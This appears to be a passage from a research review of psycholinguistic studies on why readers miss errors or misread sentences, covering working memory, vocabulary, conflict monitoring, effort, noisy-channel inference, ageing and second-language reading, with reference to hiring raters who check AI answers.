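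The IQ score came from two subtests, one of vocabulary and one of reasoning with patterns. Controlling for IQ therefore removed some of what the vocabulary test measured, yet vocabulary still predicted interference, which is a point in favour of vocabulary. But people may use working memory to solve reasoning problems. If they do, controlling for IQ also removed part of the working memory that the study set out to test.

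Controlling for vocabulary raises a similar problem. Suppose people with good memories learn more words from what they read, and knowing more words then makes them better readers. Memory would be a cause of good comprehension, but its estimated effect would shrink or disappear once the analysis included vocabulary. Alternatively, wide reading may improve both vocabulary and span scores. Either explanation could produce the same correlations, and only studies that follow people over time or train one of the abilities could distinguish them.

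When researchers control statistically for two abilities, the one they measured more accurately tends to look more important. Here they measured vocabulary with a long standardised test, and span with a single laboratory task that has no standardised version. If the span scores contained more random error, span would tend to look less important than vocabulary even if the two mattered equally.

A vocabulary test could be useful for hiring raters even if people's vocabulary is the result of a good memory. But the scores would need to predict how many errors people catch, and Van Dyke and colleagues did not test whether people noticed errors in a text.

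### Conflict monitoring

Brothers, Zeitlin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Domain-General Conflict Monitoring Predicts Neural and Behavioral Indices of Linguistic Error Processing* and found that neither memory span nor language knowledge was the main predictor. Their 77 participants were native or very early speakers of English aged 18 to 35, about half undergraduates and half from the Boston area. Participants read short stories and judged whether each made sense. In one story, lifeguards hear of sharks near the beach, and in the last sentence they either "cautioned the trainees" or "cautioned the drawer".

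People correctly rejected 90% of the anomalous stories and accepted 87% of the sensible ones. Brothers and colleagues combined the two rates into a single score for how well each person told the stories apart, so no one could score well just by rejecting everything. The scores varied widely between people.

The participants also took four tests of memory span, three of verbal knowledge, three of naming speed, and two of conflict monitoring, the ability to notice when something does not match what the task requires. In one conflict test, they saw words such as "blue" printed in red and named the colour of the print. In the other, they saw pairs of letters in quick succession. On 70% of trials, an X followed an A, and they pressed one button. On 10%, a different letter followed the A, and they had to stop themselves and press another. They got 97% of the common pairs right but only 81% of the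 rare ones.

The table shows how strongly each ability is linked to two outcomes, with the other abilities held constant. The numbers are on a standard scale, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large.

| Ability | Noticing anomalies | Reading comprehension tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict monitoring | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Working memory | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Verbal knowledge | 0.09 | 0.46 |

Verbal knowledge and working memory strongly predicted how well people answered questions about passages, but neither significantly predicted who noticed the anomalies. This fits neither of the simple views well, and it suggests that a rater could do well on an ordinary comprehension test and still be mediocre at catching mistakes. Brothers and colleagues found the same link with conflict monitoring in a second group of 37 people who read different sentences.

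The estimate for conflict monitoring is imprecise, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.54, and the one for working memory runs from about −0.13 to 0.31. The intervals overlap so much that the two abilities may matter about equally.

The conflict score also came mostly from the letter task, since accuracy in naming colours contributed little to it. It partly overlapped with language ability, as people who were more accurate on the rare letter pairs also pronounced more uncommon words correctly, with a correlation of .46. The statistical method had to divide what the two abilities share between their separate scores, so some of what was attributed to conflict monitoring could be due to word knowledge.

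The anomalies in this study were words that clashed with their stories, such as "drawer" in a story where lifeguards caution someone. "Tranquillizing stimulants" and "survivors" are hard to catch because they fit their stories. Detecting anomalies that fit may depend more on precise word knowledge, which would explain why reading skill predicted detection in the studies by Hannon and Daneman but verbal knowledge did not in this study. People in this study also saw the last sentence of each story one word at a time, so they could not look back at it the way readers in the eye-movement studies did.

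Language knowledge may also matter mainly below a certain level. The third of participants with the least verbal knowledge scored 2.3 for telling good stories from bad, compared with 2.7 for the rest, although this pattern was not statistically significant (p = .08). Brothers and colleagues suggest that small differences in knowledge matter little among fluent native speakers, but more among people still learning the language. If they are right, a vocabulary test could help an employer screen out people whose vocabulary is too limited for the job, but it would be a poor way to rank those who pass.

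Conflict monitoring may not be a fixed ability either. The letter task is fast and repetitive, and people who let their attention drift will press the usual button when they shouldn't. They may also accept a story about a drawer because they weren't concentrating. The link between the two tasks could therefore partly reflect how hard each person was trying that day.

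## The view that readers differ in the effort they choose to spend

The third explanation of shallow reading is that people differ in how soon they accept an interpretation that seems adequate, and in how much they trust a plausible meaning over the actual wording.

*The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* (Ayasse, Hodson and Wingfield, 2021) gives the example "The dog that the tall man bit was large". Working out who bit whom takes some effort. Someone who picks out only "dog", "man" and "bit" may wrongly assume that the dog bit the man, since men rarely bite dogs. But this shortcut usually works, because most sentences describe likely events.

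### A limit or a policy

Stopping early is more like a policy that a reader could change, whereas a reader cannot get a better memory or a larger vocabulary just by deciding to. Stopping early leads to the same wrong answers as a poor memory or a small vocabulary, so we cannot tell the causes apart by counting errors.

Raising the stakes is one way to test whether people misread because they stop early or because they have reached a limit. They should improve when mistakes matter more or when they expect questions, unless they have reached a limit. The evidence is mixed. Reder and Kusbit's warnings did little to help people notice distorted questions, which suggests a limit. But Ayasse and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Chapman and Hallowell that measured listeners' effort by how much their pupils widened. When listeners expect a test, their pupils usually widen more for sentences with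 an unusual word order, though this difference can disappear when the experimenter tells them simply to listen for the meaning.

Another way is to measure how hard people work on the sentences they get wrong. Low effort on those sentences would suggest that people stopped early. If they work as hard on them as on the sentences they get right, a limit on their ability is more likely.

The distinction between ability and effort is not always sharp. Readers with little working memory have to work harder to analyse the same sentence, so they have more reason to stop early. Better pay or clearer instructions might still persuade them to continue, but would not help someone who is already doing all they can.

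### Self-regulated reading

In 2006, Elizabeth Stine-Morrow and colleagues proposed a model of reading in which people manage their own effort. *Memory and comprehension for health information among older adults* (Chin, Payne and colleagues, 2014) summarises it. In this model, readers divide their attention between recognising words, combining the words into ideas, and imagining the situation the text describes. They give each as much attention as their purpose requires, so two people can understand a text equally well while dividing their attention differently.

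Researchers estimate this division from the time people spend on each word. Readers slow down for long and rare words. They also pause at the ends of clauses and sentences, and pause longer when they have more new ideas to combine. Researchers use the extra time per new idea to measure integration, the work of fitting the ideas together.

Older adults often spend more time integrating ideas than younger adults do, especially at the ends of clauses, and perform similarly. Stine-Morrow and colleagues see this as compensation. An older reader who combines ideas early has less to hold in mind at the end of the sentence.

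Chin and colleagues tested part of this idea with 107 people aged 60 to 88. They read 48 sentences of 18 words each, one word at a time and at their own pace, and recalled each sentence aloud. Half the sentences were about high blood pressure and related conditions, and half were about general topics. People who spent more time integrating what they had read at the ends of clauses recalled more (a correlation of .40), but time spent integrating at the ends of sentences had almost no link with recall (−.05).

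Vocabulary had a stronger link with recall (.68). People with larger vocabularies also spent more time on integration at the ends of clauses, but this extra time had no clear link with their recall. Among people with small or average vocabularies, extra time went with better recall, so they seemed to have more to gain from pausing, even though they did it less.

That pattern fits the idea that some readers could do better by dividing their time differently. But people may also pause longer because they have understood more and so have more to combine. The study had no younger group, so it cannot show that older adults were making up for a disadvantage. It also scored recall of the gist, so a reader could score well while getting an important detail wrong.

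There is some evidence that these habits can change. *The Effects of Sustained Literacy Engagement on Cognition and Sentence Processing* reports that older adults in a reading programme increased the time they spent on integration more than a control group did. The programme may have changed how they chose to read, or practice may have made them better at combining ideas.

### Working out what the writer meant

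People can also misread a sentence after taking in every word, if they decide that the writer made a mistake. The noisy-channel account treats reading as a guess about what the writer meant, given that writers sometimes leave out words or mix them up. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, set out the theory, which uses Bayes' rule:

P(meant | written) ∝ P(meant) × P(written | meant)

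The left side is the probability that the writer meant a particular sentence, given what is on the page. It is proportional to the product of two probabilities. The first is how likely the writer was to mean that sentence, before considering what is on the page, which depends on how plausible the sentence is and how common its grammar is. The second is how likely a writer who meant that sentence would be to produce the words on the page.

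Suppose a leaflet about a painkiller contains the phrase "no fewer than eight tablets a day". The writer may have meant a minimum, as written, or may have meant "no more than eight" and made a slip. Reader A thinks that 95% of writers in this situation mean a maximum and 5% a minimum, and that 1% of writers use the opposite word by mistake. The calculation for A is:

- **Maximum:** 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095
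- **Minimum:** 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495

The minimum is about five times as likely, so Reader A takes the phrase literally and may notice that the advice is dangerous. Reader B is more certain that a leaflet would give a maximum. Reader C shares Reader A's expectations but thinks slips are more common.

| Reader | Expects a maximum | Expected rate of slips | Probability that the writer meant a maximum |
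|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 16% |
| B | 99.9% | 1% | 91% |
| C | 95% | 10% | 68% |

B and C both conclude that the writer meant "no more than eight". Neither has been lazy, and in conversation their conclusion would usually be helpful. But the same conclusion is a problem when checking an AI answer, because the person who receives it may follow the words as written.

Bader and Meng describe 2013 experiments by Gibson and colleagues that support the account. People read sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered questions about who received what. They followed the literal wording only about half the time, but nearly always followed it in sensible versions. Adding "to" before "the daughter" would fix that sentence. People rarely reinterpreted sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which need a larger change. Readers may therefore be most likely to overlook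 an error when a small change would correct it.

Expectations also depend on what else people have been reading. In experiments with German sentences, Bader and Meng found that people gave more non-literal interpretations when few of the sentences were implausible. If the same applies to raters, someone who has just read fifty correct answers may be more likely to read the correct meaning into a wrong one.

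The account also suggests why older adults might rely more on context. Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021), in *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, argue that older listeners have stronger expectations because they have more experience of language, while hearing loss gives them less reason to trust the sounds. In their experiment, 87 German speakers aged 18 to 68 listened to speech. Mishearing depended on how clearly people could hear the sounds, and most wrong answers resembled the spoken word more than they fitted the context. This suggests that listeners were not simply guessing from context. Hearing loss does not make print less clear, so only the point about experience would apply to reading.

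### Plausibility against grammar in speech

Amichetti, White and Wingfield (2016), in *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, tested how often listeners chose a plausible meaning over the literal one. In their first experiment, 24 younger adults and 24 older adults with good hearing for their age heard sentences such as "The eagle attacked the rabbit" and "The rabbit attacked the eagle", some of them in the passive. After each sentence, they named who did the action or who received it.

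Both the older and younger groups followed the literal meaning less often when it was implausible, but still did so most of the time. Older adults gave fewer literal answers overall, but implausibility did not affect them significantly more than it affected the younger group.

The second experiment used harder sentences and compared three groups of 24: younger adults, older adults with good hearing, and older adults of the same age with mild to moderate hearing loss. The simpler sentences were like "The eagle that attacked the rabbit was large", and the harder ones named the attacker second, as in "The rabbit that the eagle attacked was large". Each type also had an implausible version in which the rabbit attacked the eagle.

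Implausible meanings reduced literal answers most in the group with hearing loss. At the volume used in the experiment, these participants could repeat 95.6% of single words, compared with 98.3% for the younger adults. They could therefore hear most of what the speaker said. The next table shows how much of the variation in literal answers each factor explained when Amichetti and colleagues added the factors one at a time, from left to right.

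| Sentence type | Working memory | Hearing | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, plausible | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Simpler, implausible | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Harder, plausible | 24% | 2% | 8% |
| Harder, implausible | 10% | 12% | 1% |

Working memory helped predict answers to all four sentence types, although the result for simpler implausible sentences fell short of statistical significance. Hearing ability improved the predictions only when grammar and plausibility conflicted. The noisy-channel account would predict this if people with hearing loss trust the words less. But hearing loss may also make listening more tiring and leave less capacity for processing the grammar, which would produce the same pattern.

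Age usually added little once Amichetti and colleagues had taken working memory and hearing into account, but this does not show that age is unimportant. Age overlaps with both factors, and because they entered it last, their analysis attributed the overlap to working memory and hearing.

### Measuring effort separately

Amichetti and colleagues suggest that older listeners rely on plausibility to save effort, but they did not measure effort. Without a separate measure, effort can explain almost any result. Researchers could say that a skilled reader who makes mistakes wasn't trying, or that a weak reader who does well was trying hard. Slow reading could be a sign of effort or of daydreaming. The noisy-channel account has a similar weakness when researchers use it to explain differences between people, because they can find a set of expectations that would produce any answer. To test it properly,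 they would have to measure each person's expectations first.

Ayasse and colleagues tackled this problem by measuring listeners' pupils, which widen during demanding mental work. They tested 20 younger adults and 40 older adults, whose average age was about 76. Each person heard 128 sentences of the same types as in Amichetti and colleagues' second experiment, but a few words longer. One of the harder, implausible sentences was "The parent in the striped shirt that the toddler scolded was tired". Two seconds after each sentence, listeners got a yes/no question, such as whether the parent did the action.

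Older people have smaller pupils that change less in size. To allow for this, Ayasse and colleagues measured each person's pupils in front of a bright screen and a dark one, and expressed later changes relative to that range. They used the pupil's widest point during the two seconds of silence before the question.

Harder grammar and implausible meanings both reduced accuracy. Sentences that combined the two were especially difficult for older adults, who did no better than chance on them.

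If people choose the plausible meaning to save effort, their pupils should widen less when they do so than when they correctly follow the grammar. Younger adults showed this difference on the harder sentences (p = .011) but not the simpler ones (p = .66), while older adults showed it on the simpler sentences (p = .028) but not the harder ones (p = .31).

Ayasse and colleagues suggest that people save effort by relying on plausibility when the grammar is demanding but manageable. Younger adults could analyse the simpler sentences with little effort, so relying on plausibility saved them almost none. The harder sentences may have been too difficult for many older adults, who stopped increasing their effort because they did not expect more effort to help.

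The older adults' results on the harder sentences look more like a limit on ability than a choice to stop early. If they had simply saved effort by always choosing the plausible meaning, they would have answered nearly all the implausible sentences wrong. They got about half right, which is what guessing would produce. Their pupils also widened by similar amounts whether they were right or wrong.

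Surprise could also explain the wider pupils, since a listener who correctly understands that a toddler scolded a parent may be surprised. Surprise should then have had the same effect when younger adults understood the simpler sentences, and it did not. But they probably misunderstood few of those sentences, which would make the comparison imprecise.

Even if pupil size does reflect effort, the study compares different sentences heard by the same people. It shows that people may make less effort on some sentences they get wrong, but not that the people who make the most mistakes generally make the least effort. The study also used speech, which listeners could not replay. Readers can go back to a difficult sentence, and Cooper's readers did so when they had words to remember.

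### Intelligence, speed and reading time

In *Executive function and intelligence in the resolution of temporary syntactic ambiguity*, Engelhardt, Nigg and Ferreira point out that if stopping early is a sensible strategy, more able people might do it as often as anyone else, especially when nothing depends on the answer. To test this, they recruited 174 people aged 14 to 37 through schools and public advertisements, which gave a wider range of ability than most studies of students.

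Participants read garden-path sentences and versions with the clauses reversed. They read at their own pace and answered a yes/no question about each sentence. They also took tests of intelligence, of inhibition (the ability to hold back a response), and of speed, measured by how quickly they pressed a key when an X or an O appeared. The table shows how these scores correlated with accuracy. A negative correlation in the last column means that slower people made more mistakes.

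| Sentence type | Correct answers | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with slow key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dress"-type verbs, garden path | 39% | .25 | −.23 |
| "Hunt"-type verbs, garden path | 21% | .18 | −.21 |
| "Dress"-type verbs, clauses reversed | 91% | .11 | −.04 |
| "Hunt"-type verbs, clauses reversed | 52% | .14 | −.02 |

More intelligent people and those who pressed the key faster understood more of the garden-path sentences. Speed mattered more for garden-path sentences than for reversed sentences (p = .02). Intelligence showed the same pattern, but the difference was borderline (p = .053). Inhibition had no clear effect after Engelhardt and colleagues removed the variance it shared with intelligence.

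These results count against the idea that the most able readers take shortcuts as often as everyone else. But the correlations with intelligence are small. At the largest, .25, intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The intelligence score also drew heavily on vocabulary, which on its own correlated at .30 with accuracy on garden paths with "dress"-type verbs. The link with intelligence could therefore partly reflect knowledge of the language. Engelhardt and colleagues did not test working memory, and they could not examine ageing because no participant was over 37.

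Reading time did not correlate significantly with accuracy for any type of sentence, though it should have if effort simply meant taking longer. But some people may take longer because they are careful and others because they are struggling, and these effects could cancel out. The link with key presses doesn't rule out effort either, since people who are paying attention press faster. The study did not measure how hard each person was trying, so it cannot show whether the less accurate readers could have done better.

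### Reading with and without questions

Experimenters can also try to change people's effort. Haigh, Hanif and de Bruin (2022), in *Diving into a pool or volcano?*, tried this online with 40 adults aged 18 to 35 and 40 aged 65 to 80. Each person read 180 sentences at their own pace, with a question after every sentence in one part of the experiment and no questions in the other. Half of the participants had the questions first.

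Haigh and colleagues measured how long people spent on a key word in each sentence. In some sentences the context made that word likely, as in "The farmer milked the cow". In others the context suggested a different word, as when parents go to a pet shop to buy a cow.

| Average time on the key word | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 527 ms | 564 ms |
| Older adults | 837 ms | 910 ms |

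People read slightly faster when they had to answer questions, but the difference was not significant (p = .13). They also rated the two parts as similarly demanding. Older adults read more slowly throughout, but the questions did not affect them differently.

This does not show that people read with the same care whatever the task. The questions were easy (both age groups answered about 98% or more correctly), so people had little reason to read more carefully. Those who had the questions first may also have kept reading the same way in the part without questions. Because that part had no questions, Haigh and colleagues could not check how well people had understood it.

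Likely words sped up reading by similar amounts in both age groups, so there was no sign that older adults depended more on context. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* reports two large studies of reading times in which predictability had a larger effect on older adults. A more demanding task weakened this effect, which suggests that using context takes effort too. If so, readers who are short of capacity may not always be able to rely on their expectations. Neither paper shows whether older adults more often believed something the text did not say, because reading an expected word quickly is different from misreading an unexpected one.

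Haigh and colleagues also suggest that motivation may explain part of the large speed difference between the age groups. Younger people may have taken part for the money and hurried, while older people may have been more interested in doing the task properly. If so, a comparison of younger and older paid raters could partly reflect why they took the job.

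## Why second-language readers may read less deeply

Limited memory, weak knowledge of the language and lack of effort could all make people misread more in a second language. Second-language readers usually know fewer words, recognise them more slowly and work harder to follow a sentence. Researchers have also proposed two explanations specific to these readers. One is that they build a less detailed grammatical structure than native speakers do. The other is that they build the same structure but have more trouble retrieving it from memory.

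Any extra misreading by second-language readers could come from low proficiency or from learning the language later. If low proficiency is the cause, an employer could use a language test to identify the people affected, whatever language they grew up with. If learning the language later is the cause, even people who pass a demanding test might misread more than native speakers. The two causes are hard to separate because many studies compare native speakers with people who are both non-native and less proficient.

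### The competing accounts

Clahsen and Felser proposed the shallow structure hypothesis in 2006. They argue that people have difficulty building abstract grammatical structure in a second language, and so rely more on what the words mean and what is plausible. Take the sentence "After the mother dressed the baby in the living room laughed very happily". A second-language reader might use the words "mother", "dressed", "baby" and "laughed" to imagine a sensible scene without working out that "the baby" is the subject of "laughed".

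Some second-language readers seem to follow context closely. Pan and colleagues used sentences like "Bill glanced at the customer with strong suspicion" and "Bill glanced at the customer with ripped jeans". An earlier passage led people to expect more detail about either the glance or the customer. *Working memory and L2 sentence processing* (Cunnings, 2022) reports that second-language readers read faster when the sentence matched that expectation. Native speakers used the context when they answered questions, but it did not affect their reading times. The capacity theory predicts the opposite, since readers who are short of capacity should have trouble using context.

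Cunnings's own account, from 2017, is that second-language readers build much the same structures as native speakers but more often retrieve the wrong information from memory. When people reach "him" in "The boy said that the lady spoke to him last night", they search their memory for a male person, and only the boy fits. If "the man" replaces "the lady", both the boy and the man fit to some extent, and readers may retrieve the wrong one. Cunnings suggests that second-language readers are more prone to this because they give more weight to who the text is mainly about. After a garden path, they may also retrieve the analysis they had abandoned.

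Slow word recognition and imprecise word knowledge may also be enough to explain why second-language readers read less deeply. Under Hopp's lexical bottleneck hypothesis, understanding sentences in a second language depends on how well a person knows the words. Someone who is still recalling what a word means has less time and attention for the grammar. If that is the whole explanation, native speakers should make the same mistakes under similar strain, and second-language readers should stop making extra mistakes once they know the language well enough.

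The shallow structure hypothesis predicts that readers who never work out the structure will often answer that the mother laughed. Cunnings's account predicts that readers who work it out but keep their first analysis will know that the baby laughed and still believe that the mother dressed the baby.

Researchers can test Cunnings's account against the word-knowledge account by changing a noun in a sentence without making the sentence longer. In "John saw the book that the man with the newspaper read happily", the book and the newspaper are both things a man could read. If "coffee" replaces "newspaper", only the book fits. Cunnings's account predicts that the "newspaper" version will be harder to read, whereas slow word recognition should make both versions about equally hard, provided that the two words are equally familiar. The accounts overlap, though, because Cunnings accepts that people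 with precise word knowledge may suffer less interference.

The shallow structure hypothesis and the word-knowledge account make the most different predictions about highly proficient second-language readers. If word knowledge is the whole problem, those who know words as well as native speakers do should analyse grammar equally well, but some of them should still do worse if grammar is a separate problem.

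### Correcting a garden path

*Reanalysis processes in non-native sentence comprehension* (Fujita and Cunnings, 2021) describes two studies from 2016 which suggested that people have particular trouble correcting their first analysis of a sentence in a second language. In one, by Pozzan and Trueswell, people acted out spoken instructions like "Put the frog on the napkin onto the box". Listeners tend at first to take the napkin as the place to put the frog. Eye movements showed that native and second-language listeners did so to a similar extent, but second-language listeners more often carried out the wrong action. Many moved the frog to the napkin and then to the box, which suggests that they had understood the end of the instruction without dropping their first analysis. They did no worse than native speakers when the instruction was "Put the frog that's on the napkin onto the box", which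 prevents the mistake.

Jacob and Felser had native and second-language readers read sentences like "While the gentleman was eating the burgers were still being reheated in the microwave". Both groups slowed down equally when they first reached the words that revealed the garden path, but native speakers then slowed down more in rereading and other later processing. Jacob and Felser concluded that second-language readers are more reluctant to start or finish correcting their initial analysis. Second-language readers also gave more wrong answers to questions like "Was the gentleman eating the burgers?", but they did so even when a comma prevented the garden path, so some of the difference must have a more general cause than reanalysis.

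Fujita and Cunnings tested what people still believed after reading garden-path sentences. Their first experiment compared 40 native English speakers with 40 second-language readers from the University of Reading, who had 16 first languages between them. The second-language readers' English was upper-intermediate to advanced, with an average score of 72 out of 100 on the Oxford Placement Test and a range of 52 to 89.

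Each sentence disappeared before readers saw a question with two possible answers. After the sentence about the mother and the baby, the question was either "What happened?" (the mother dressed herself, or she dressed the baby) or "Who laughed very happily?" All the sentences used verbs like "dress", so readers could not use general knowledge to justify the wrong answer. In a later experiment, another 80 people chose between two pictures after sentences like "After the lady woke up her husband in the apartment drank some coffee".

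| Wrong answers in Fujita and Cunnings | Native speakers | Second-language readers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the mother dressed, garden path | 42% | 50% |
| Whom the mother dressed, with comma | 12% | 18% |
| Who laughed, garden path | 25% | 40% |
| Who laughed, with comma | 7% | 5% |
| Pictures of the first clause, garden path | 31% | 43% |
| Pictures of the first clause, with comma | 17% | 19% |
| Pictures of the second clause, garden path | 19% | 35% |
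| Pictures of the second clause, with comma | 8% | 7% |

Native speakers did almost as badly as second-language readers on the question about dressing. After a garden path, native speakers gave the wrong answer 42% of the time and second-language readers 50% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant. The comma cut errors by about 30 percentage points in both groups, so it mattered far more than whether the reader was a native speaker. But each person answered only six questions of each type, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

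The groups differed more on the question of who laughed. After garden paths, second-language readers answered it wrong 40% of the time and native speakers 25% (p = .035). When the sentence had a comma, both groups nearly always answered correctly. The difference after garden paths counts against Cunnings's account, because readers who build the right structure should know who laughed. The shallow structure hypothesis fits this result better, but if second-language readers often failed to correct the structure, they should also have done clearly worse than native speakers on the dressing question.

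In the picture experiment, second-language readers made more errors than native speakers after garden-path sentences (p = .012) but not after sentences with a comma. The evidence that garden-path sentences affected them more than native speakers was borderline (p = .066).

Fujita and Cunnings also recorded eye movements, using the same method as Slattery and colleagues. At least a week before answering the questions about the mother and the baby, the same 80 people read texts containing sentences like "After the neighbour visited Ken's mum decided to prepare himself a cold drink". Readers who take "Ken's mum" as the subject of "decided" should slow down at "himself". The table shows how much longer people spent on "himself" or "herself" when it did not match the subject.

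| Extra time on a mismatched "himself" or "herself" | Native speakers | Second-language readers |
|---|---|---|
| After a garden path | 105 ms | 108 ms |
| With a comma | 136 ms | 131 ms |

The two groups reacted almost identically. This is the study's best evidence against the shallow structure hypothesis, because second-language readers could hardly have reacted this way if they rarely found the right subject. But the results are averages over many sentences, so they do not rule out that readers missed the right subject in some of them.

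It is not clear why second-language readers reacted to "himself" like native speakers but more often gave the wrong answer about who laughed. They may have worked out the structure and then lost track of it once the sentence had disappeared. The mother and the baby can both laugh, but confusing the two cannot fully explain the errors, because the sentences with a comma mentioned the same two people and second-language readers made only 5% errors on those. The abandoned analysis must also play a part, perhaps because a reader who still thinks of the baby as being dressed finds it harder to recall that the baby laughed.

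The last experiment tested whether readers' first, mistaken interpretation of a sentence affected how they read the next one. People read "When the mother dressed her son at home called the dog", then a sentence saying the mother was dressing either herself or her son for a ceremony. The version about her son contradicts the first sentence, in which she dresses herself, so it should slow readers down, but less if they still partly believe that she dressed him. Fujita and Cunnings concluded that second-language readers correct the structure much as native speakers do but fail to fully erase the first interpretation from memory. Slattery and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about native speakers, so the difference is probably one of degree.

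### Interference from other people in the text

If second-language readers are more prone to interference, they should also show it in sentences without a garden path. Felser and colleagues tested this in 2009 with Japanese speakers reading English sentences like "John noticed that Richard had cut himself with a very sharp knife". Here "himself" can only refer to Richard. The second-language readers still spent longer on "himself" when the first person was John than when it was Jane, while native speakers did not. John seems to have distracted them because he is male and comes first.

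By contrast, Felser and Cunnings found in 2012 that German speakers slowed down on first reaching "himself" if the first person mentioned was not male. Cunnings takes both results as signs that second-language readers briefly consider the first person mentioned. That may be right, but the account is hard to test if a slowdown counts in its favour whether or not that person is male. When tested without time pressure, second-language readers in both studies understood such sentences as native speakers did, so the interference seems to have been temporary.

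### What proficiency explains

Several studies suggest that proficiency makes a large difference. In one that Cunnings describes, Dallas and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read sentences like "The umpire asked which football the coach threatened before the game". The sensible versions had "player" instead of "football". Native English speakers and the more proficient Chinese speakers showed the usual brain response to a word that makes no sense, but the less proficient Chinese speakers did not. A combined score from three memory tests did not predict the second-language readers' responses.

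Coughlin and Tremblay found a similar result with English speakers reading French. Highly proficient readers slowed down at pronouns with the wrong number, such as a singular where the sentence needed a plural, but intermediate readers did not.

*Processing to learn noncanonical word orders* describes a larger study of 141 German-speaking adolescents learning English. They listened to questions and relative clauses and chose the matching picture. Proficiency predicted how well they corrected their first interpretation of the harder clauses, as measured by their eye movements, speed and accuracy. There was no evidence that working memory or cognitive control predicted this. But the effect of proficiency is easier to detect when proficiency varies widely, and it probably varies more among teenagers still learning English at school than among people who have already passed an English test.

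The purpose of reading matters too. In *Second language sentence processing in reading for comprehension and translation*, Lim and Christianson (2012) had 36 Korean speakers and 32 native English speakers read plausible and implausible sentences that contained relative clauses but were not garden-path sentences. The second-language readers used grammar in much the same way as the native speakers, but how they read and how well they understood varied with their proficiency and with whether they were reading to understand or to translate. Lim and Christianson concluded that second-language reading differs from native reading in degree rather than in kind, and that second-language readers use good-enough processing strategically. If so, clearer instructions might improve some people's reading even if their English stays the same.

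None of this shows that proficiency accounts for the whole difference. Testing that requires comparing native speakers with non-native speakers who know the language about as well. *When actions and looks don't line up* comes close to this comparison. It studied adults who had learned English second, in childhood, and for whom it had become the dominant language. Correcting a misreading of a garden-path sentence still took them more processing effort than it took native speakers. But dominance only means that they knew English better than their other language, so they may still have known it less well than native speakers. The extra effort also does not mean that they ended up with the wrong interpretation more often.

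A comprehension test may miss this problem, because second-language readers who understand ordinary English as well as native speakers may still do worse when they have to abandon a first interpretation. In Fujita and Cunnings's first experiment, both groups correctly answered 93% of the questions about the ordinary sentences mixed in with the test items. The groups also showed almost no difference on ordinary sentences in the picture experiment.

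### Working memory in a second language

If reading in a second language uses up more working memory, people with high reading spans should cope better. Dussias and Piñar found some support for this in 2010, using questions like "Who did the policeman know killed the pedestrian?" Readers may first take this as asking whom the policeman knew, and then have to correct themselves at "killed". Among the second-language readers, only those with high reading spans behaved like native speakers. Cunnings also reviews several studies that tested other complex sentences and found no effect of span.

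The language of the span test may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers have given it in readers' first language, their second language, or both. A person who reads English slowly may recall fewer words in an English span test even if they have an excellent memory. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Shin found that the test's correlation with reading comprehension depended on its language and on how researchers gave and scored it.

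*The role of verbal working memory in L2 sentence comprehension* looked at this overlap directly in 34 German speakers with advanced English. Those with higher reading spans also scored higher on two indirect measures of their experience with English. Reading span predicted how well they understood three types of complex sentences, with no sign that it mattered more for one type than another.

The study is one of the few to connect these three things, but it doesn't establish whether memory or experience improved comprehension. MacDonald and Christiansen raised the same problem for native speakers. The study also found no difference between sentence types, but 34 people are too few to detect a small one.

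Testing memory span in the reader's first language avoids part of this problem. Keating did this in 2010 with English speakers reading Spanish text, some of which had adjectives with the wrong gender. Native Spanish speakers slowed down at the errors whether the adjective was near its noun or further away. As a group, second-language readers slowed down only when the two were close together. But second-language readers with higher memory spans in English reacted more strongly to the errors at both distances, which is better evidence that memory itself helps.

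Even there, the explanation could be interference. The longer sentences put another noun between the subject and its adjective, as in "El vestido de la muchacha es rosada" ("The dress of the girl is pink"). "Rosada" is feminine, so it agrees with "muchacha" (girl) but not with "vestido" (dress). A reader could miss the error by linking the adjective to the wrong noun, without running short of memory.

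### Missed anomalies

The experiments most directly relevant to rating test whether people notice errors, and few of these have compared first and second languages. Some researchers expected people to do better in a second language, because studies of decision-making had suggested that a foreign language makes people think more carefully and rely less on intuition. If the same were true of reading, second-language readers should be more likely to notice the error in a question about Moses and the ark.

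Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues (2021), in *Moses or Noah?*, found the opposite. They recorded the eye movements of Dutch speakers with good English who answered questions in both languages. The participants missed more anomalies in English, but they missed more than half overall, so reading in a first language did not guarantee noticing them. Their eye movements at the anomalies were broadly similar in the two languages. Because the same people read in both languages, differences in memory or diligence between native and non-native speakers cannot explain the result. Dhaene and colleagues think the extra mental load of a foreign language left people with a less complete analysis of what the words meant.

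Other comparisons have been less clear. In a 2017 master's thesis, *The effect of semantic illusions on L1 and L2 sentence processing*, Vaessen ran two experiments with Dutch speakers who had learned English later. They missed more anomalies in English when they heard the questions. When they read the questions one word at a time, they missed about the same number in both languages, though they tended to respond more slowly to anomalous questions in English. Proficiency did not affect how many they missed in either experiment.

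Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *The how and the when of semantic illusions*, tested 40 native Portuguese speakers who also spoke German. Twenty-one had learned German before the age of ten, and 19 had learned it at school as teenagers. They read sentences a few words at a time, without being able to go back, and said whether each one made sense. Some sentences contained anomalies, such as authorities burying the survivors of a plane crash in the Alps.

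Anomalies led to wrong answers in both languages, and the effect was larger in Portuguese. The effect did not depend significantly on when people learned German or on which language they knew better. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that people detect anomalies equally well in a first and a second language.

In the raw figures, though, the late learners missed 43% of the anomalies in German, while the early learners and a separate group of native speakers missed about 33%. Fernandes and colleagues compared errors on anomalous sentences with errors on sensible ones. If people with weaker German also reject more sensible sentences, this comparison shows a smaller effect even though they are no better at noticing anomalies. The study was also small, and Fernandes and colleagues estimated that their analyses of errors had a 20% to 78% chance of detecting the effects in question.

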